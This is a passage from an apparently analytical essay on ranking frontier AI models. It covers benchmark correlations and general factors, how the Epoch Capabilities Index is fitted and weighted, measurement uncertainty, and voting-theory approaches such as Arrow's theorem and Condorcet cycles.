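Zhu tested the extra dimensions in a similar way, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement held across linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted these benchmarks less well overall. Zhu's comparison with random data supported only one factor. The others are most likely real but too small for that test to detect in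 a sample of 96.

A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes instead of one, labelled fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. It gives each AI model a value for each ability, and gives each benchmark four positive weights that determine how much each ability counts towards the score on that benchmark. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-axis version predicts scores left out of the fitting far better than a one-axis version.

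The data alone don't determine these axes. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, or about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs of the estimation produced different axes. To get a stable answer, the builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups and 18 older or smaller models in different positions.

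Most of the predictive gain seems to come from the extra axes rather than the assumptions, since the margin over the one-axis version was about nine times the margin over a four-axis version without the assumptions. But the table also includes people. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. No single axis can fit both patterns, so some of the gain must come from differences between people and AI models, which don't matter for ranking AI models. The legacy axis also can't help rank today's leading models, because nobody has tested them on the benchmarks that define it.

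### Why agreement over years says little about today's leaders

Height and vocabulary both grow with age, so they are strongly correlated in a sample that covers many ages, such as a school with pupils aged five to sixteen. Within a single class, height barely predicts vocabulary.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose a model's score in each category is the sum of a general level, which varies between models with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and a separate strength or weakness in that category, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. If all these parts are independent, the correlation between any two categories is

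$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

Models released over several years differ greatly in general level. If the spread (standard deviation) of general levels is three times that of the separate strengths, the correlation is 9/(9+1), or 0.9. If the spread of general levels among models released in one season is only half that of the separate strengths, the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25+1), or 0.2, even though the models are just as specialised as before.

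Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on the range of models compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a window narrow enough for rankings to really differ. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that its own capability scale correlates at 0.88 with release date across 757 models and at 0.93 with the ECI across 504, but it acknowledges that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks".

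One remedy is to subtract the time trend from every benchmark and analyse what remains. When Zhu did this, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop is −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. When each model had one entry instead of separate entries for different effort settings, the drop was 24 points.

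Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got a similar result from 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after he removed the trend over time. He also looked at models released close together, for which the trend hardly matters. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer takes the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. He may be right, but seven models is a very small sample, and he didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. He has stronger evidence that a general factor remains after the trend is removed, since all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71.

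So the single order is weaker among models from the same period than in the headline figures, but it still exists. It is probably weaker still among the three or four best models at any moment, because they differ even less in general capability. None of these studies has enough data to measure that directly.

A related doubt is that a general factor may reflect model size rather than capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance and tracked the number of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Kearns concludes that existing methods "mistake LLM scale for a capability", and that the general factor earlier researchers found is best explained as a stand-in for size.

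His own results only partly support this. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves a good deal of correlation that size doesn't explain. In his preferred model, which includes size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into two large factors and a smaller one. But it split in almost the same way when he kept the curve and left size out, so the curve seems to explain most of the split. Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity.

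The criticism matters less for the frontier than it first appears, because every rule will put a model that is better at everything ahead, even if it is better only because it is bigger. Kearns's point does matter for what the general factor is, and therefore for whether that factor will last.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to work on all the abilities at once.

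Psychologists have debated a similar question for over a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence was the cause. Later theorists showed that the same correlations can arise without a general intelligence, for instance if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Finding a general factor in test scores therefore shows that the scores are correlated, but doesn't establish that they have a common cause.

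AI history has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, while early language models overtook specialised systems on one language task after another by learning to predict ordinary web text. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. The large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though developers might spend that money even if training on one industry's tasks helped with the others.

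A better test would give models an unusual task that no developer had prepared them for and check whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks qualify. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of surprising results. Haznitrama and colleagues used pattern puzzles that look a little like such a test, and the near-zero correlation points towards the contingent world. But they also found that models often misread the pictures, so the puzzles may have measured visual perception more than reasoning.

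If developers' priorities change, the single order remains stable in the deep world, where a company can't advance in coding without advancing in everything else. In the contingent world, the order lasts only as long as every leading developer keeps working on everything. A company in that world could deliberately hold back in one dangerous area while improving in the rest, and a few companies with different specialities could end the single order within a generation of models.

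### What this means for each rule

The index rule benefits most from the correlations. When benchmarks agree this well, almost any sensible weighting will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one, so the exact weights hardly matter for that comparison. They can still decide the order of closely matched models, because those models differ largely in ways the general factor leaves out. An index would also have a firmer meaning in the deep world, where it would estimate something real, than in the contingent world, where it would average separate achievements and someone would have to defend the weights.

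Dominance is harder to achieve than the correlations suggest. Take two contemporaries at random and compare them in $K$ categories, with bell-curve scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every two categories. The difference between the models in any category is then the sum of a shared part and a separate part with equal spreads. One model is ahead everywhere only if the shared part outweighs every separate disadvantage, which means it has to be the largest of $K+1$ equally spread random numbers. The chance of that is $1/(K+1)$, and the other model has the same chance, so one of the two dominates with probability

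$$\frac{2}{K+1}.$$

One model dominates the other 50% of the time with three categories and 18% of the time with ten. At a correlation of 0.8, about as high as any of the averages above, the figure for ten categories is still only about 46%. A model is even less likely to dominate every rival at once.

The any-dimension rule, by contrast, counts too many models as advances. In the example with ten categories and a correlation of 0.5, each model beats the other in at least one category in the remaining 82% of cases. In those cases, the model released later would count as an advance over the earlier one, even if it were weaker on average.

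Because of the general factor, a newer model usually beats older ones at everything, so the non-dominance rule removes most old models from the frontier. This fits the small Pareto frontier that Shan and colleagues found in their five-category data. The general factor is much less useful for separating the models that remain. A developer whose new model is the best at something can expect it to be non-dominated on release, even if a rival has a clearly higher general level.

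## How is a capability index built, and what does a lead on it mean?

Ranking models by general capability requires combining each model's many test results into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets its weights from a statistical fit, while other indexes use weights that people chose. The method can change which model ranks first, and it affects the apparent size of the lead even more.

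### From benchmark scores to an ECI value

An ordinary average fails when models have been tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) develops the method behind the ECI using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. With so many scores missing, a model tested mostly on school arithmetic would have a higher average than one tested mostly on research mathematics, regardless of which model was better.

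Their solution was to estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. The idea resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A model far below a benchmark's level scores close to 0%, a model far above it scores close to 100%, and in between the score rises along an S-shaped curve. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

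$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The formula uses one number for each model, its capability $C_m$, and two for each benchmark: a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the estimates for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score

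$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21(150-145.4)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.966}} \approx 72\%.$$

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates closely matched models well, but only over a narrow range of ECI scores.

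The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, but they can be estimated from the scores because the benchmarks have models in common. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and this lets us compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second. Ho and colleagues fitted all the scores at once, choosing the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

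Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate. The published ECI is the average of that range, and a 90% interval shows its width. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

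The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, because only the differences matter, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the zero point and the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. GPT-4 was below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a quarter of the gap between that model and GPT-5. That is 5 points on the present scale, so GPT-4 would be at 125.

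The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well, with the fit explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the prediction errors fit the "Claudiness" pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

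### Which benchmarks count most

The ECI has no published list of weights, but some benchmarks still influence it far more than others. Epoch AI's formulas imply how much. Let $p$ be a model's expected score on a benchmark. One more ECI point raises $p$ by about $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$, and the typical random error in the score is proportional to $s_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $s_b$ is the benchmark's noise level. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives the information that the benchmark provides about the model, which is proportional to

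$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,p(1-p)}{s_b^2}.$$

Benchmarks with little noise whose scores rise steeply with capability count most in the index, and each benchmark counts most for models that score about 50% on it. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would provide almost seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model with an index score of 145. A model with an index score of 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI would provide little information about it, and WeirdML would provide about a third more.

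So the ECI isn't quite the weighted average in the index rule, which uses the same weights for every model. It respects dominance when two models have taken the same benchmarks, since with fixed difficulties and slopes a higher score on any benchmark can only raise the estimate. This isn't guaranteed when they have taken different ones. Suppose X beats Y on all ten benchmarks that both have taken, but X also has a very poor result on a video benchmark that Y never took. X may then have the lower ECI. According to Lewis, Epoch AI leaves out vision benchmarks when it scores models that can't process images, so a model that processes images badly can get a lower ECI than it would if it couldn't process them at all.

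A simpler way to build an index is to set the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which averages scores on nine benchmarks grouped into four equally weighted categories.

| Category (25% each) | Benchmarks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
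| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Besides the percentage weights, Artificial Analysis also chose how to convert benchmark results into scores. AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects, produces an Elo rating, the kind of rating used in chess. The company subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore raises the benchmark score by 0.05 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 0.75 points to an index that runs to 100. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that increase to 1.5 points, just as doubling the benchmark's weight would.

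The two approaches can rank models differently. In June 2026, on an earlier version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56 and GPT-5.5 a score of 55. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, GPT-5.5 is ahead by 158.7 to 157.7. Both gaps are small, and either could be noise. But a company that had promised not to take the lead could cite the index that ranks its model second, while its critics could cite the one that ranks it first.

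Hand-set weights are easier to argue with, because anyone who thinks coding deserves 40% can recalculate the average. Nobody can pick the ECI's weights to favour a particular company, but people still choose its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They allow users to give more weight to benchmarks they trust or care about, which would make the ECI partly hand-weighted.

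### What the weights leave out

Neither kind of weight measures danger unless somebody designed it to. The ECI weights a benchmark by how well it separates models, whatever it tests. If every current model scored about 2% on a test of help with biological weapons, the test would provide almost no information about which model is generally better, so it would have little influence on the index. A new model that scored 10% might worry a government a great deal, but that result might barely raise its ECI score. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber capabilities, which includes many benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out.

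An index can also be designed to reflect economic importance, as Artificial Analysis does with its indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights capabilities by how often each one appears in real tasks in the field. For finance and accounting, it gives 30% to agentic knowledge work, meaning jobs with several steps and tools, and 25% to business knowledge. This weighting is a better guide to usefulness than a benchmark's slope, but frequency isn't the same as value, since a task that comes up once a year may be the one a client pays most for.

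Ranking first on a general index also doesn't mean a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Percentages and odds

The units of the scores can change which model leads, even when everyone agrees on the weights. For example, two models, P and Q, compared on two equally weighted benchmarks could rank one way by average score and the other way by average log-odds. The log-odds of a score $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

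| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average percentage | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 50% | 74.5 | 4.60 |
| Q | 95% | 56% | 75.5 | 3.19 |

Which of two models, P and Q, leads an index can depend on whether it averages percentages or log-odds. On the first of two benchmarks, P fails one task in 100 and Q fails five. On the second, Q scores six points higher. Averaging percentages puts Q ahead by one point, because its six-point lead outweighs P's four-point lead. Averaging log-odds puts P comfortably ahead, because Q fails five times as often on the first benchmark, which makes that gap much larger than the one on the second.

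Which units are better depends on the use. Someone who wants to leave a model unattended may care a lot about it failing once in 100 tasks instead of five times, while someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Q. A weakness of log-odds is that a few wrongly marked questions near the top of the scale can outweigh a real difference elsewhere, because going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%.

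Epoch AI's change of method includes a switch of this kind, which can reverse a lead even though few readers of a leaderboard would notice it. Suppose P and Q take two benchmarks with the same difficulty, slope and noise, and we hold those values fixed. The original least-squares fit ranks models by their average percentage, which puts Q ahead. The current fit describes the scores with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its estimate of a model's capability depends only on the sum of the log-odds, which puts P ahead. The example is artificial, and Epoch AI limits the problem near 100% by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%.

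Dominance depends only on the order of scores on each benchmark, so the conversion doesn't affect it. P and Q are each ahead on one benchmark, so neither dominates the other in either unit.

### Error bands and moving values

The uncertainty in the leading models' ECI estimates is larger than the gaps between them. These were the top four in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which still estimated uncertainty by the older method of refitting the index to resampled data.

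| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro would be about 61%. The true figure may be higher, because some of the error is shared. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing the positions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no error bands. For models well above GPT-5, part of the uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches beyond these two fixed points, and that uncertainty moves all their scores up or down together without changing their order.

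Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor test of whether one model leads another. A better test is to take the thousands of plausible versions of the whole scale that the Bayesian fit produces and count the share in which the first model is ahead. A promise not to advance the frontier could refer to that share, for instance by counting a new model as an advance only if it is ahead in more than 90% of the versions.

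The leading models are also the hardest to place on the index. They score near 100% on old benchmarks, so their position depends heavily on the newest and hardest ones, where few models have done well. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult these newer benchmarks are. Under the current rules, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so a model that scored above 90% on every existing benchmark could not get one until there were harder benchmarks.

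New data can also change old values, because the fit estimates all values together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 when GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Such changes can reverse the order of two models. In an early snapshot of the ECI, with models up to September 2025, Epoch AI scored the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro two points above OpenAI's o3, released in April. In the September 2026 data, the same Gemini model is about a point below o3. Part of the shift comes from a change in method, since the early snapshot scored a model's different effort settings separately. Whether that Gemini model passed o3 therefore depends on the version of the index, even though neither model changed. A developer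 making a checkable promise about an index should say which version it will use and on what date.

The index can mislead in ways its error bands don't cover. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low values despite being very capable in their own field, so a model could lead the world in mathematics and never come near the top of the index. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are, and there is some evidence that makers of models with downloadable weights do this more aggressively. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch AI counters selective reporting with its own tests and those of independent leaderboards, but independent tests don't help if the developer has trained for the benchmark.

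### What a ten-point lead means

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Rearranging the formula makes this precise. The log-odds of a model's expected score equal $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, so ten more points always add $10\alpha_b$ to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever the model's starting ECI. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI.

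Lewis argues that the relative sizes of gaps on the ECI come from the assumed curve and not from the data. On the S-curve, raising a benchmark score from 88% to 95% takes more than three times as much capability as raising it from 50% to 57%, while on a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two steps are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and Lewis points out that they fitted almost equally well, with explained variance differing by less than half a percentage point. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the scale's designers stipulated it.

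He considers this part of the problem fairly minor. The correlation between ECI values and models' simple rank on the index is about 0.97, so the broad picture would look similar under other reasonable curves. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. He sees no reason why this should hold for both chess puzzles and science questions. Without the assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models' capabilities. We could still say which model was ahead, but there would be no fact about whether one gap was twice another.

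The benchmarks also change as the models do. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that newer models were built for. The top ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model. Lewis suggests that some of this apparent acceleration may come from the benchmarks, but he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The fit that produces the index may also already account correctly for the steeper slopes.

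His last objection would apply even if the fit were perfect. The ECI would then measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which need not rise in proportion to their skill in the subject being tested. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test when you score 4 is probably better at maths than you, but not necessarily 50% better.

Everyone agrees that Claude Opus 4.6 is a better model than Claude Opus 4.5, but whether it was a huge leap depends on the scale. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update added 5 points, compared with 23 for the step from Claude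 3 Opus to Opus 4.5.

This makes Epoch AI's claim about impressiveness hard to defend. Lewis also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps double the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the change felt gradual because more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the data on older models is too sparse. Either explanation may be right, but the example shows that equal distances on the fitted scale don't have to seem equally impressive to people.

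Lewis still grants that people can roughly order some gaps, and that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in some absurd transformation of it. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 24 points, and the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 is less than one. Only a very strange curve would make the second gap larger than the first. But the index can't support fine distinctions, such as a rule that a three-point lead is "meaningful" and a two-point lead isn't, because a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. A developer could still adopt such a rule as a convention, since people can check an agreed number even if it has no deeper meaning.

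A gap can also be measured in time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that level, in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. This figure uses only the order of the models and their release dates, so stretching the scale would not change it. However, it shares any errors in the index's ordering, and it depends on when companies choose to release their models. The case that matters most to a promise about the frontier is a new model that has just taken first place, and nobody can know how many months ahead that model is until a rival reaches its level.

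## Can counting wins across benchmarks replace weights?

An index needs weights, and its result also depends on how the scores are spaced. The alternative is to count wins: each benchmark ranks the models, each ranking counts as one vote, and the model that does best in the vote leads. Spacing then no longer matters, because a ranking contains no distances, but the choice of benchmarks still acts as a choice of weights. Under one popular way of counting, adding a weaker model to the list can also change which model leads.

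### Two ways to count

Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it ranks higher on more benchmarks than it ranks lower. Average rank orders models by the average of their positions on each benchmark. Without ties, this gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Some AI leaderboards use mean win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins, which also gives the same order.

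These are the ranks of models A, B and N from the earlier example, with each category standing in for one benchmark.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Computer use | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |

N beats A and B in coding and computer use, so it wins under pairwise majority, and it also has the best average rank. On the equally weighted index, A was a point ahead because N trailed it by 10 points in maths. When we count wins, N's 2-point lead in coding offsets that deficit. Ignoring the size of each lead is reasonable if a point in coding and a point in maths aren't comparable. But then a model can come first overall with tiny leads on most benchmarks, even if it fails badly on the rest.

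Another possible rule is that a new model advances the frontier if it beats every model in the reference set by pairwise majority. This rule is easier to pass than dominance, because a model that dominates a rival always beats it by majority. It is harder to pass than non-dominance, because a model never beats a rival that dominates it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to leaderboards that use only rankings. If there are several benchmarks and at least three models, no method of combining the rankings can do all of the following:

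- work for every possible combination of benchmark rankings;
- always produce a complete and consistent order, as a single benchmark does;
- put X above Y whenever every benchmark does;
- avoid having one benchmark that always decides the order, whatever the others show;
- order X and Y using only how the benchmarks rank those two, regardless of any third model.

Arrow called the last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Average rank violates it, as an example below shows. Pairwise majority satisfies it but can produce an inconsistent order. Dominance meets every condition except completeness. Rodemann and Blocher chose to accept that it leaves many pairs unranked.

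Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted index because the index uses the scores themselves, not just their order. If the weights are fixed, each model's index depends only on its own results, so adding a new model can't change the order of the existing ones. We therefore have to choose between a method that depends on the size of the gaps between scores and one that violates at least one of Arrow's conditions.

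### Three models in a circle

Gordienko and colleagues show in *Beyond Arrow* how pairwise majority goes wrong on real data. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with results from HELM, a Stanford project that measures the accuracy, speed and other properties of language models. These are the results of three models on the formal logic questions, with faster and shorter answers counted as better.

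| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so majority voting has no winner. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

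The models date from 2023 and 2024, and two of the three measures concern efficiency, so the table isn't evidence about today's frontier. But the same pattern of ranks could occur with coding, maths and computer use. Suppose three developers release models X, Y and Z in that order, and Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, each on a majority of measures. If people compare each new model only with the last winner, Y and Z both count as advances, and releasing X again would count as a third. The reference set therefore has to include all earlier models, in which case Z doesn't count as an advance because X beats it.

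Gordienko and colleagues found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, counting a subject if any three models formed a circle on any three of six measures. That is an easy test to meet, because 23 models give up to 1,771 trios to search for each choice of measures. A circle matters for the frontier only if it includes the top models. In smaller groups of three to nine models, compared on accuracy, time and length, one model beat all the others in 84% of cases.

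### How a weaker model can change the order

Average rank never produces a circle, because it gives every model a number and numbers have an order. Its weakness is that a model's number depends on which other models are on the list.

For high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, although neither model's results had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time without changing GPT-3.5's rank on time.

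In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the top 15. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so first place may have changed in fewer subjects. In the history example, the top two kept their places.

Adding poor models can change which model comes first, though, even when all the categories are capabilities. Suppose we add two models to our example, each with 50 in coding and 30 in computer use, and with maths scores of 75 and 73. A and B both dominate them. But N scores only 70 in maths, so it drops from third to fifth in maths and its average rank worsens from 1.67 to 2.33. A is still second in everything, so its average rank stays at 2.00 and it now leads. A's developer could therefore take the lead from N by getting two such models listed.

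Decision analysts have argued about reversals of this kind since Belton and Gear demonstrated one in 1983, according to *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. HELM's developers originally ranked models by mean win rate because their tests used different scoring methods, and averaging such scores is hard to justify. They switched to mean scores for a 2025 leaderboard. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), they worried that win rates depended on which models were on the list and could change with small differences in score.

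The same paper makes a good case for win rates, which are harder to rig by training a model on the test questions. It assumes that such training would give a model a perfect score on any task its developer chose, and calculates how many tasks the model would need to reach the top. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate but 13 under the average score. An average score rises with the size of each gain, whereas under win rate a perfect score counts no more than any other first place.

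Pairwise majority did no better than the average on those 24 tasks, with a median of 12. So average rank protects best against training on the test, but it is vulnerable to changes in the list of models, which pairwise majority withstands better. That vulnerability matters much less if one body fixes the reference set in advance.

### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the rankings under which majority voting always gives a consistent order.

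The best-known condition is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if you can place the models along a line so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent order, provided the number of voters is odd.

With three models, the condition means only that at least one of them never comes last. It fails in the circle above, where GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length. It holds for questions on human ageing, where the three models were GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. The older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and was never last, and it beat each of the others by two votes to one.

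The researchers tested 3,486 settings, each pairing one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of measures. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 settings where the measures were all versions of accuracy, but only a third of those where the measures included time or length.

For comparing capabilities, the first figure is too optimistic and the second probably too pessimistic. The four versions of accuracy differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they were bound to agree. Coding and maths are less alike, but they tend to rank models similarly because of the general factor, whereas more accurate models are often slower. The counts also depend on how the researchers broke ties. With random tie-breaking, the share of single-peaked settings fell from 41% to about 30%.

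Majority voting can also succeed without any of these patterns. *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether the majority order happens to be consistent and, if not, whether one model still beats all the others. If neither is true, it suggests a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside the group. In a comparison of seven older machine-learning methods by accuracy and speed on 80 datasets, only four datasets had one of the patterns that guarantee consistency. But 40 had a consistent order, another 21 had one method that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

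A clear winner is enough to decide which model leads. Gordienko and colleagues found one in both of the task collections they used to study rigging, including one with 4,507 models. They treated each task as a voter and measured only accuracy. This is encouraging, although the tasks within a collection are more alike than the categories people argue about.

### Variety makes rankings less stable

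Zhang and Hardt tested whether rankings become less stable as tasks disagree more. For eleven leaderboards that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order of those top models. On more than half of the leaderboards, they could move a model by at least half the length of the ranking.

They also tested seven leaderboards that average scores. They simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a task without changing their order. This affects the overall ranking as giving the task less weight would. The correlation between disagreement among tasks and instability was 0.96 for these leaderboards and 0.61 for those using win rates. The instability figures describe the worst changes the researchers could find, so ordinary additions would disrupt the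 rankings less. Still, a leaderboard that covers more varied abilities will tend to have a less secure leader, whether it averages scores or uses win rates.

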